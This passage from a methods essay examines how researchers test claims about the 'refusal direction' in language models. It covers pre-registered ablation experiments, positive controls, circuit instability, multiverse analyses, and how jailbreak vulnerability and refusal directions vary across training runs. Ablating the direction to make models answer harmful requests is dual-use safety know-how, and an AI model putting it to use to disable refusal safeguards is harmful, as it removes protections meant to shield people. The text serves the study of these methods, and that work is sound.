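| Positive control | The same code, test prompts and judge, applied to Llama-3 8B and its published refusal direction, must give a rise of at least 50 points |
| Sample size | All 200 harmful requests in both conditions, with no early look |
| Success | The 95% interval for the rise lies above 50 points, at most one random direction does as well, at least 95% of outputs are coherent, the 90% interval for the change in MMLU lies within 2 points of zero, and the positive control passes |
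| Failure | The 95% interval lies below 50 points, or at least two random directions do as well, provided that the outputs are coherent and the positive control passes |
| Inconclusive | Any other result |
| Pilot history | Three layers and four versions of the judge's instructions, all tried on selection prompts. Model M has never run on the test prompts |

The threshold of 50 points follows from the word "most", because Model M refuses nearly every plain harmful request. If the true rise is 60 points, the whole interval has about an 80 percent chance of lying above 50 with 200 requests. With 39 random directions, the rank test can reach the 5 percent level even if one of them matches the real direction. The coherence and MMLU conditions come from the joint criterion for ablations. The plan doesn't include adding the direction to harmless requests, because the claim is about necessity, not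 sufficiency.

The three possible results below all meet the coherence and MMLU conditions. In each, the ablated model refuses one request that the unmodified model answered.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered without ablation | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Answered with ablation | 150 of 200 | 66 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Rise in points (95% interval) | 73 (67 to 79) | 31 (24 to 38) | 53 (46 to 60) |
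| Rise from the best random direction | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Rise in the positive control | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| Verdict | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |

Result A supports the claim for plain English requests without a system prompt. The researcher hasn't tested jailbreak prompts or what the direction represents, so the result can't support a claim about either.

Without a plan, a paper would probably report Result B as a discovery. The effect is real and ten times as large as that of the best random direction. But the model still declines to answer about two thirds of the requests, so the claim about most refusals is wrong for this direction. The researcher can still report the 31 points as a sound estimate, having fixed the measurement method in advance. The failure doesn't rule out a better direction in Model M, because this one may be a noisy estimate.

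The interval in Result C includes 50. Adding prompts until it no longer does would be another form of stopping at a favourable moment. The researcher could register a larger test, but would need about 2,260 prompts for an 80 percent chance of success if the true rise is 53 points. It is probably more useful to report that removing the direction stops about half of refusals.

If the ablation had raised answers by only 2 points and the positive control by only 5, the result would also be inconclusive. A fault in the code or the judge that hid the known effect in Llama-3 8B could also have hidden a large effect in Model M.

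### When the positive control fails

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a failed positive control in a study of which parts of a request's moral content influence refusal. One test measured how much of the refusal direction lies in a "moral subspace", the set of all combinations of three directions that separate moral text from neutral text. The score is the length of the refusal direction's projection onto the subspace, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

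Reblitz-Richardson published the decision rule before computing the subspace or the refusal direction. The refusal direction would count as partly moral only if it scored at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of scores for random directions, drawn to vary in the same way as the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson also described the null result in the plan and called it more publishable than a positive one, which reduced the temptation to search for a positive result.

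The positive control removed each moral direction from the subspace in turn and scored it against the other two, which should give high scores. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with activations averaged over the words of a text, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.64, while the 95th percentile for random directions was about 0.26. At the last token before the answer, where the model's refusal direction is defined, the control scored only 0.40 to 0.47 and random directions reached 0.557. A low score for refusal at that position would have been uninformative, because even moral directions score no higher than random ones there.

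The cause is that activations at this token vary in very few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the main axes of variation. If $D$ axes carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the ratio is $D$. It was 14.7 at this token and over 40 across the words of the text. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, a random direction typically has a projection of $\sqrt{3/14.7} = 0.45$ onto any three-dimensional subspace. If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the figure would be 0.03.

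A low participation ratio doesn't always make the test useless. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was also low, but the positive control scored 0.53 and the random directions 0.48. Researchers therefore have to run the control on each model and at each position where they want to interpret a low score.

### Stating what the test could have detected

Even when the positive control passes, a null result is evidence only against effects large enough for the test to detect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. At 80 percent, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. If an ablation changes the outcome on 10 of 100 prompts, five in each direction, the standard error is 3.2 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points.

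This limit can be confused with the observed value. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgement and reported that no connection was detectable above a cosine of 0.10, but 0.10 was the cosine observed. Random directions reached 0.41 at the 95th percentile, and the test added a margin of 0.05, so only a cosine above 0.46 would have counted as a connection.

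Reblitz-Richardson handled another limit, sample size, better. According to a power calculation registered in advance, one comparison needed about 140 pairs of matched requests, but the study had 42. The estimated difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson reported it as unresolved, as expected from the calculation.

More data doesn't always help. Reblitz-Richardson found that a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave erratic results because the model already refused 83 to 100 percent of the harmful requests, which left little room for refusal to rise. The same intervention had a consistent effect on moral judgement, so it was working. A calculation from the saved results showed that no feasible number of further prompts would help. The experiment needed requests or an intervention that left room for change.

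### Changing the plan openly

Plans sometimes contain mistakes, and following a faulty plan wastes the experiment. A dated amendment lets readers check what changed and whether the researcher had already seen the results. Reblitz-Richardson published each change to the analysis before running the calculation it affected.

The study's main conclusion changed repeatedly, according to its amendments. With 11 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal depends on features outside the moral subspace, because one effect exceeded the minimum detectable effect and another didn't. That comparison was unsound, since two effects of nearly equal size can fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Reblitz-Richardson weakened the conclusion after comparing the effects directly with 23 pairs, then replaced it after a further analysis.

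Reblitz-Richardson later tested this last verdict on 19 new pairs. The results from those pairs alone were in the same direction but inconclusive. The main result pools the new pairs with the original 23, under a rule registered beforehand. Pooling gives a more precise estimate, but the original pairs had already shaped the hypothesis, so only the 19 new ones test it independently.

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, separates its results by when the researchers planned the experiments. They registered a set of interventions and the main predictions, added two experiments as timestamped amendments before running them, and labelled several later controls as post hoc. After a repeat on a second dataset, they limited one finding to the first dataset.

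Readers also need to be able to trust the record's date. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, "pre-registered" means that the researchers saved a prediction in a file before collecting the data and recorded the file's timestamp and hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It can show that the file has stayed the same since someone else received the hash, but not when the researchers wrote the file. A public registry provides an independent date. The paper states that its records are local and identifies the predictions that the researchers didn't register.

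### Thirteen hypotheses rejected out of fifteen

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) makes registration part of a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Bugaud tested the procedure on a claim about Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of the network's internal state that don't vary with the input.

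1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on networks that played no part in developing it. On 300 fresh networks, Bugaud's prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the registered cut-off, 97.8 percent of the networks it flagged were correct, and it found 92.0 percent of those it should have flagged.
2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism directly, with controls and several doses. All 393 of Bugaud's controlled interventions on the proposed mechanism had the expected effect.
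3. **Validate.** The researcher tests the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings. It held in all 160 cases when Bugaud scaled up by a factor of 12.5.

Bugaud registered thresholds in advance that were strict enough to reject 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. The two that passed could have done so by luck, because testing more candidates makes a false positive more likely. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, 15 independent false hypotheses would have a 54 percent chance of producing at least one success, but a strong result on fresh networks makes luck a much less likely explanation.

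The rule of three also applies to perfect scores, so with 160 successes in 160 cases, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

This design is hard to copy for large language models. Elman networks can be small enough to train by the hundred, so Bugaud could treat each network as one case and make a claim about the whole population. Training 300 large chat models for a single test would be far too expensive. Most studies of refusal use many prompts and a few models, which limits them to claims about those models. The procedure may suit language models just as well, but Bugaud's results don't show whether it does.

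### Objections to registration

Interpretability researchers often can't know which layer or component matters until they have looked, so a plan written too early could commit them to a bad experiment. Researchers usually work in two stages to avoid this. They first explore with the estimation and selection prompts, changing whatever they like and keeping a log. They then freeze the direction and the analysis, register the plan and run the test prompts once. Vaccaro also allows plans with several steps, provided the rule for each step is set in advance. For example, a researcher could commit to using a named second set of requests if the model refuses fewer than 80 of 100 pilot requests.

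This division means that the researcher has to keep back prompts that could have improved the estimate, and that an unexpected finding has to wait for a second experiment unless the paper presents it as exploratory. Even during exploration, writing down a guess and a probability before each run takes a few minutes and makes it harder to believe afterwards that the result was obvious.

Another objection is that if an experiment costs little to run and its code is public, anyone can rerun it to check the result. Vaccaro cites economists who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easier to try many versions, and that public code reproduces the version that worked without revealing those that didn't. Rerunning the same prompts with the same settings will also reproduce any part of the original result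 that was due to chance.

The objection does have some force when reruns use new prompts. If several independent groups test a claim on their own prompts, their results may be more useful than the original researcher's registration. Independent groups have tested the refusal direction this way, but most interpretability claims haven't had such tests, so the first paper may be the only test they get.

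The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher can run the experiment privately and then write a plan to fit the result. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Hiding an earlier run then requires a false statement, which is a clear breach rather than an omission, but it may still go undetected.

The protection is better if someone else supplies the test prompts after the researcher has deposited the direction and the code. An effect that appeared by luck on prompts the researcher tried privately would then disappear on the new ones. Researchers could still run several such tests and publish only the best result. To prevent this, a registry has to show every plan, including those that never led to a paper.

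Registration also can't correct a bad measure. In an earlier paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported that a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones. Most of the difference arose because activations are larger in late layers, and adjusting for their size reduced the ratio to about 2. A registered plan with the same measure would have produced the same wrong answer. Reblitz-Richardson found the error in a fresh review after publication and doesn't claim that the written checks would have caught it.

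## Would another analyst, model or training run give the same result?

A registered plan usually covers one analysis of one set of prompts on one or a few models. Other researchers could choose a different but equally reasonable analysis, draw other prompts or study another model. The meaning of a different result depends on which of these they changed.

If a repeat disagrees with the original result and only the analysis differs, either the result depends on the method or the two methods measure different things. If only the prompts differ, the first estimate may have been noisy, or the model may handle the new prompts differently. If only the model differs, the finding can still be true of the first model, but there is less support for a claim about language models in general. The repeat may also have failed because it copied a setting, such as a layer number, that suits only the first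 model.

### Other prompts

Most of the evidence on how changing the prompts or the analysis affects results is about circuits, not directions. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections (edges) between them, that researchers say carries out a task. They usually find one by disturbing each edge, scoring it by how much the output changes, and keeping the highest-scoring edges.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample of prompts. The researchers studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: naming the person who receives something, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts from the original set with replacement) and used each one to search for a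 circuit. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges that have 10 in common have an index of 10/30, or 0.33. The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
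|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

The error for paraphrases looks lower than it should because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb task, on which one Llama model's circuits had errors of about 75 percent.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across individual prompts was often close to half the mean. With the fast approximation that most searches use, it was often larger than the mean. More prompts would give a steadier average in both cases, but if an edge's effect really varies between prompts, the average may describe few of them well.

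Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The same check takes little compute for a refusal direction. A researcher can resample the prompts used to estimate the direction, recompute it each time, and report how much its angle and the effect of ablating it vary.

### Other reasonable settings

Méloux and colleagues also tried seven versions of the search on the same prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version's circuit for the recipient task had an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit. But all seven circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82 percent of prompts. Because they don't reproduce the behaviour, the differences between them are weak evidence that it has several explanations.

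Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger comparison on the recipient task in GPT-2 small. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of replacement activations, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then generated a short statement of whether each circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was small, moderate or large.

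The flip rate is the chance that two combinations picked at random lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

| Combinations compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any two | 73% |
| Same random seed | 73% |
| Same ablation method | 70% |
| Same performance measure | 59% |
| Same circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27% |

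The most common statement, from 41 percent of combinations, described a large circuit in early layers. The second most common, from 28 percent, described a small circuit in late layers.

Much of the disagreement was about size, but analysts who found circuits of the same size would still disagree about the location 27 percent of the time. Random circuits of matching sizes differed in location 38 percent of the time, so the searches did better than chance but did not identify the location reliably.

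The chance that two real analysts would disagree depends on which settings they choose, so the 73 percent doesn't estimate it. Just over half of the circuits here came from one performance measure, because it yielded a circuit almost every time while the other three failed in 63 to 78 percent of attempts.

### Several mechanisms, or several views of one?

Two circuits can share few edges and still reflect the same computation if the model has redundant connections and the search keeps some of them more or less arbitrarily. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens often. The study used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to answer D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of them. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five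 Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands had overlaps of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Repeated searches within one band gave only slightly higher overlaps, 0.39 to 0.80, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency. Makou and colleagues then added the edges found in only one band to the edges common to all bands. On average, the added edges helped on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

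The test could have found separate mechanisms if they had existed. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They first confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The test then found that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

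Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't all reflect one mechanism, because they succeed on different prompts. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60 percent of prompts on average. Some agreement is expected by chance. For example, if two unrelated circuits are each right 70 percent of the time, they will agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58$ percent of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

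$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and here it was 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because many of the circuits barely do the task. A third of them have only ten edges, and circuits of that size are right about 51 percent of the time. If correctness depends on which of two names scores higher, that is no better than chance, and two circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever the model's mechanism. Makou and colleagues found a similar problem with a search method from the same family as Mahale's. In the larger Pythia models, that method's circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from Makou and colleagues' own method recovered 79 to 99 percent.

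The disagreement between the large circuits is harder to dismiss. They are right about 95 percent of the time, yet kappa stays below 0.05, so they fail on different prompts. Different mechanisms could explain this, but so could the replacement activations each circuit runs with in the rest of the model, since different replacements could cause different errors even if the mechanism is the same.

Researchers could settle the question by applying both tests to the same circuits. They would keep only circuits that recover, say, 90 percent of the model's accuracy, and run them all with the same ablation method. For each prompt they would record how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's, which is more informative than recording only whether the answer was right. If the circuits reflect one mechanism, these margins should correlate almost as strongly between circuits as between two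 runs of one circuit with different random replacements. Edges found in only one circuit should also improve performance wherever the other circuit works. Circuits for two rules known to be separate, as in the positive control, should fail both tests.

Until someone does this, both papers may be right about their own cases. Makou and colleagues mainly varied the inputs, while Mahale used a different task and model and mainly varied the method.

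### Running every reasonable analysis

Psychologists call an analysis repeated over all defensible settings a multiverse analysis. To run one on a refusal direction, a researcher would:

1. List the choices that could matter and the options a competent analyst could defend for each, and remove combinations that make no sense.
2. Write the claim as a rule that a program can apply, such as "ablation raises coherent, substantive answers by at least 50 points".
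3. Check each option on a known case, and drop those that fail by a standard set beforehand.
4. Run every remaining combination, and report all the results, including crashes and combinations that produced no direction.
5. Hold each choice fixed in turn to see which ones change the verdict.

Suppose there are three sets of estimation prompts, two rules for choosing the layer, two ablation methods, two judges, and tests with and without a system prompt. That makes 48 combinations. The claim holds in 40, and all eight failures involve the system prompt. The flip rate is

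$$1 - \frac{40 \times 39 + 8 \times 7}{48 \times 47} = 28\%.$$

Comparing only combinations with the same system prompt setting lowers this to 23 percent, the average of a flip rate of zero without the system prompt and 46 percent with it. The claim therefore depends on the analysis only when there is a system prompt.

The 48 results come from the same model and many of the same prompts, so a researcher shouldn't treat them as independent experiments or compute a $p$-value across them. The share of successes also depends on what is on the list, so adding three near-copies of a favourable judge would raise the share without adding evidence.

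A pre-registered plan stops a researcher from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but it can't show whether another sensible plan would have reached the opposite verdict. A multiverse analysis can show this, but without a plan the researcher could still pick alternatives that suit the result. The two work well together if the researcher registers one main analysis to decide the claim and the full list of alternatives as a check on it. Mahale registered the whole set of combinations and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome beforehand.

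Comparing results is harder when each paper uses its own settings. Mahale cites a case from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan and colleagues, 2026) in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third paper found that both were partly correct and that their results weren't comparable. Lan and colleagues call for auditing standards so that others can certify findings for use where safety is at stake. The field would develop the guidelines through continuous collaborative review.

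Mahale proposes a numerical rule for such audits. A provider could file a statement about a model only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses supports it. The most lenient version requires 80 percent, and the most common statement about GPT-2 reached 41 percent. The rule spares regulators from deciding which analysis is correct. But a false statement could still pass, because the analyses that support it may share a flaw.

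### Twelve models from three training runs

Repeating a test on another model usually changes the training data, the architecture and the safety training together. To isolate the effect of the training run, Chang and colleagues took three models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then made four versions of each by applying the same safety training with the examples in different orders, which produced 12 models.

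Refusal directions computed with the method of Arditi and colleagues were nearly identical in models from the same pretraining run, with an average cosine of 0.95. Between models from different runs, the average was −0.02, about what unrelated directions would give. Models from different runs may still refuse in the same way, because each run can represent the same information along different axes.

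Ablation greatly increased the share of plain harmful requests that each model answered:

| Pretraining run | Before ablation | Ablation with each model's own best layer and position | Ablation with one layer and position for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25% | 95–97% | 43–51% |
| 2 | 28–30% | 80–98% | 92–95% |
| 3 | 27–28% | 88–98% | 90–95% |

Ablating a random direction, tested in one model per run, changed the share by at most 2.5 points. The procedure therefore worked in all three runs, but the same layer and position did not. A researcher who used the shared setting in run 1 would have concluded that the direction explains only part of refusal there.

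Run 1 was also unusual because no candidate direction passed all the selection tests in any of its four models, so Chang and colleagues dropped the limit on how much ablation may change responses to harmless requests. They did the same for one model from run 2. The evidence that ablation affects only refusal is weaker for those five models, although nearly all their outputs were coherent.

The 12 successes out of 12 also count as only three cases for a claim about new pretraining runs, because the models come from three runs and those from the same run are close copies. With three successes in three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 63 percent. If 12 independent runs had all succeeded, it would be 22 percent.

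### The same training, different weak points

Chang and colleagues also measured which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts each model answered, sampling 20 responses per prompt. They compared models by correlating their answer rates across prompts. Because 20 samples give a noisy rate, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly, so they divided the raw correlation $r$ by the models' reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, which measure how well each model's results agree with themselves:

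$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.945 raises the correlation between two models from the same run from 0.930 to 0.984, and between models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.81. A larger set of 150 models, covering 25 mixtures of training data, gave nearly the same figures. In that set, the correlation between models from different runs was 0.811, and it fell only slightly, to 0.779, when the training data also differed.

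The seed doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original. Small differences in how the processors did the calculations had already changed the weights after the first training step.

When two models came from separate training runs on the same data, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one worked 93 percent as often on the other, so a strong jailbreak usually remains fairly strong. But the single best of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the best in only 27 percent of such pairs, compared with 67 percent when only the safety training differed. A study of why one template beats another may therefore be explaining a difference that arose by chance in one training run.

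The automatic judge missed many refusals. Correcting for its errors lowered the average answer rate on jailbreak prompts from 53 to 28 percent. Human labels on four models still showed a gap between runs, so the judge didn't create it. The gap in the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses.

### Carrying a direction from one run to another

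If two runs use the same mechanism but lay it out along different axes, rotating one run's activations to match the other's should make its refusal direction work there. Chang and colleagues recorded both models' activations on the same instructions, half of them harmful, and found the rotation $R$ that brought the first model's activations $X$ closest to the second's, $Y$:

$$\min_{R}\;\|XR - Y\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^{\mathsf{T}}R = I.$$

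The constraint means $R$ can rotate or reflect the activations as a whole but can't stretch them. The researchers then ablated the carried-over direction in the second model and compared the rise in answered requests with the rise from ablating that model's own direction. A relative rise of 1 means the two directions worked equally well.

| Direction ablated | Mean relative rise | Range over 12 models |
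|---|---|---|
| From another model of the same run, not rotated | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| From another run, not rotated | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| From another run, rotated | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| From another run, with a rotation fitted to mismatched instructions | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

Rotation makes the direction work, but this doesn't prove that the two runs share a mechanism. The rotation was fitted to harmful and harmless instructions together, so it could have learned where the second model separates them, and that contrast defines a refusal direction. Fitting it to harmless instructions alone would be a stricter test. About half of the fitted activations also came from chat markers that are the same in every prompt. Without them, the cosine between the carried-over direction and the run 1 models' own directions fell from over 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30.

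The relative rise also didn't consistently increase with the quality of the match. Some carried-over directions with a best cosine of about 0.5 worked as well as the model's own, while others with a best cosine above 0.9 produced a relative rise of only 0.59 to 0.79. Chang and colleagues conclude that the direction can be carried over, but not that it is the second model's own.

Another experiment tested whether the refusal direction helps explain why the runs answer different jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, it set one model's projection onto its own refusal direction to the level in a model from another run, measured in standard deviations from each model's average. Matching this one number per prompt closed 49 percent of the gap between the correlation across runs and the correlation within a run. Assigning the same numbers to the wrong prompts made the two models differ more.

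So about half of the difference between runs passes through this direction, at least in these models. The result depended on which layer was edited. This edit was at layer 13 of 16, which the usual selection rule excludes as too late. The same edit at layer 11, the setting shared by all models, closed only 3 percent of the gap.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a long text between the request and the answer, so repeating a test on one changes more than the weights. Yang and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, found that steering against refusal worked far better when the model wrote new reasoning than when they held the original reasoning fixed. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the refusal direction carries over to a reasoning model if only one of them let the model reason again.

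Winninger's results on the Qwen 3 reasoning models give the original claim less support, because ablating one direction worked well only in the smallest model. The larger models may refuse through several directions, or the one direction may have been a poor estimate. To find out which, a researcher would have to search again for the layer and position in each model and check whether adding the direction causes refusal. If adding it causes refusal but removing it doesn't prevent refusal, the larger models probably have another way to refuse.

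## Can a direction pass the tests and still be misdescribed?

A direction can control refusal on new prompts, beat random directions and work in several models, and still be mislabeled. Arditi and colleagues called theirs a refusal direction but acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger. Ablating and adding the direction can't show which of these it represents, because a model that no longer represents a request as harmful will also stop refusing it.

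A direction that passes the tests can also be wrongly described as the single direction that controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever its signals along two directions add up to more than 4, and each signal is 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Ablating either direction on a harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 along either one makes it refuse a harmless request. Both directions pass both tests, so a researcher who had found only one could easily mistake it for the only refusal direction.

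### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven concern safety or content policy. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. Each direction was computed from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

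The researchers describe the typical cosine between two of these directions in Gemma as 0.4 to 0.6. In their full table, 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 lie above it and 11 below. The highest cosine is 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest is slightly negative. Directions computed from fresh samples of prompts in the same category had an average cosine of 0.97 or more, so noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

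A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal signal than it seems, because 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two categories could reach that figure just by differing from ordinary prompts, even in unrelated ways.

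Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. At the main dose, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of harmful requests and 93 percent of harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the directions act as one control for whether the model refuses. But at that dose the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Averaging their results at lower doses shows a gap in how many harmless requests Gemma refuses:

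| Dose | Seven safety directions | Four other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 22% |
| 30 | 65% | 39% |
| 60 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% |

The researchers acknowledge that the results converge to nearly identical values at high doses. The directions might still offer the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, with some needing a larger dose to reach the same point. This sweep can't show whether they do, because Gemma already refused 89 to 97 percent of harmful requests at the lowest dose.

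The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests beyond its abilities, it cited its own limitations every time it refused a harmful request. One steered model, asked how to steal money from an old lady, replied that it couldn't because it had no body. The pattern was weaker in Llama. Steered along the same direction, it most often complained that the request was unclear, but only in 40 percent of cases.

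To check that the directions didn't simply track topics, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. One of the six rewrites had a large effect, raising refusals based on the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others changed the count by 4 to 7 in the way the researchers expected, and two changed it slightly in the opposite way. These results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

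### What remains after the safety direction is gone

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The researchers removed one direction computed from harmful requests and measured how often each model still refused:

| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
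| Four safety categories from one benchmark | 0–6% | 2–11% | 0–11% |

The researchers put the remaining refusal rate in the non-safety categories at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which fits most of these figures but not those for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen. They chose test prompts that Gemma refused, so Llama and Qwen may not have refused some of them even before the ablation. In Gemma, the ablation stopped nearly all the safety refusals and more than half of the others. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a mechanism, but the non-safety refusals must also have another source.

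The researchers also argue that a direction built from an even mixture of all 11 categories suppresses refusal broadly. In their main table, it is listed as removing 81 percent of refusals in Gemma, 70 percent in Llama and 87 percent in Qwen. But in their detailed tables, the Qwen figure matches a direction built only from harmful requests, and the Gemma and Llama figures match the best of five samples of short, plainly refused questions. The evenly mixed directions removed 46, 38 and 35 percent on average. The case for one large shared component is therefore weaker than it appears in the summary.

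The case for separate mechanisms has a similar weakness, since the choice of prompts may explain why one category's direction fails to stop refusals. In Gemma, a direction from 32 harmful prompts in one dataset removed under 2 percent of refusals. Another direction, from 32 prompts in the same dataset filtered using its refusal labels, removed 76 percent.

### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make a stronger challenge in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They report several independent directions that each mediate refusal, and "concept cones" made up of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative, so even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions. If they are right, the claim that a single direction mediates refusal is wrong even for harmful requests, the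 only kind of refusal that Arditi and colleagues tested.

A defender of the single-direction view can reply that many directions will appear to work if they partly overlap with the true one. Suppose a direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one. Adding 10 units along it moves the activation 5 units along the true direction, so doubling the amount added makes up for the partial overlap. Ablating it removes only $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of the true component, and that share can't be increased because ablation already removes everything along the chosen direction. One true direction could therefore explain why, in the 11 categories, adding any of the directions causes refusal but ablating most of them does little.

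This reply doesn't explain why a direction that removes 96 percent of Gemma's safety refusals removes only 25 percent of its other refusals. It also doesn't explain directions that are independent of one another, since an estimate that overlaps with the true direction isn't independent of it. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that one well-chosen direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests in many models. That claim doesn't require the direction to be unique or to cover every kind of refusal.

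### What does refusal depend on?

A different approach is to ask which information about a request moves the model along its refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with an interchange test:

1. Write pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with managing them honestly.
2. Run both and record the activations.
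3. Run one request again with its partner's activations swapped in, and measure how far this moves the model along the refusal direction just before it answers.
4. Repeat the swap for only part of the activation, and divide the new movement by the movement in step 3.

If $P$ projects onto the chosen part of the activation space, the restricted swap is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + P(\mathbf{x}_{\text{partner}} - \mathbf{x}).$$

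If the full swap moves the refusal projection by 10 and the restricted swap moves it by 3, the transfer is 0.3. Reblitz-Richardson restricted the swap to the main directions along which moral texts differ from neutral ones, and also measured movement along a direction for moral judgement:

| Number of moral directions swapped | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
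| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

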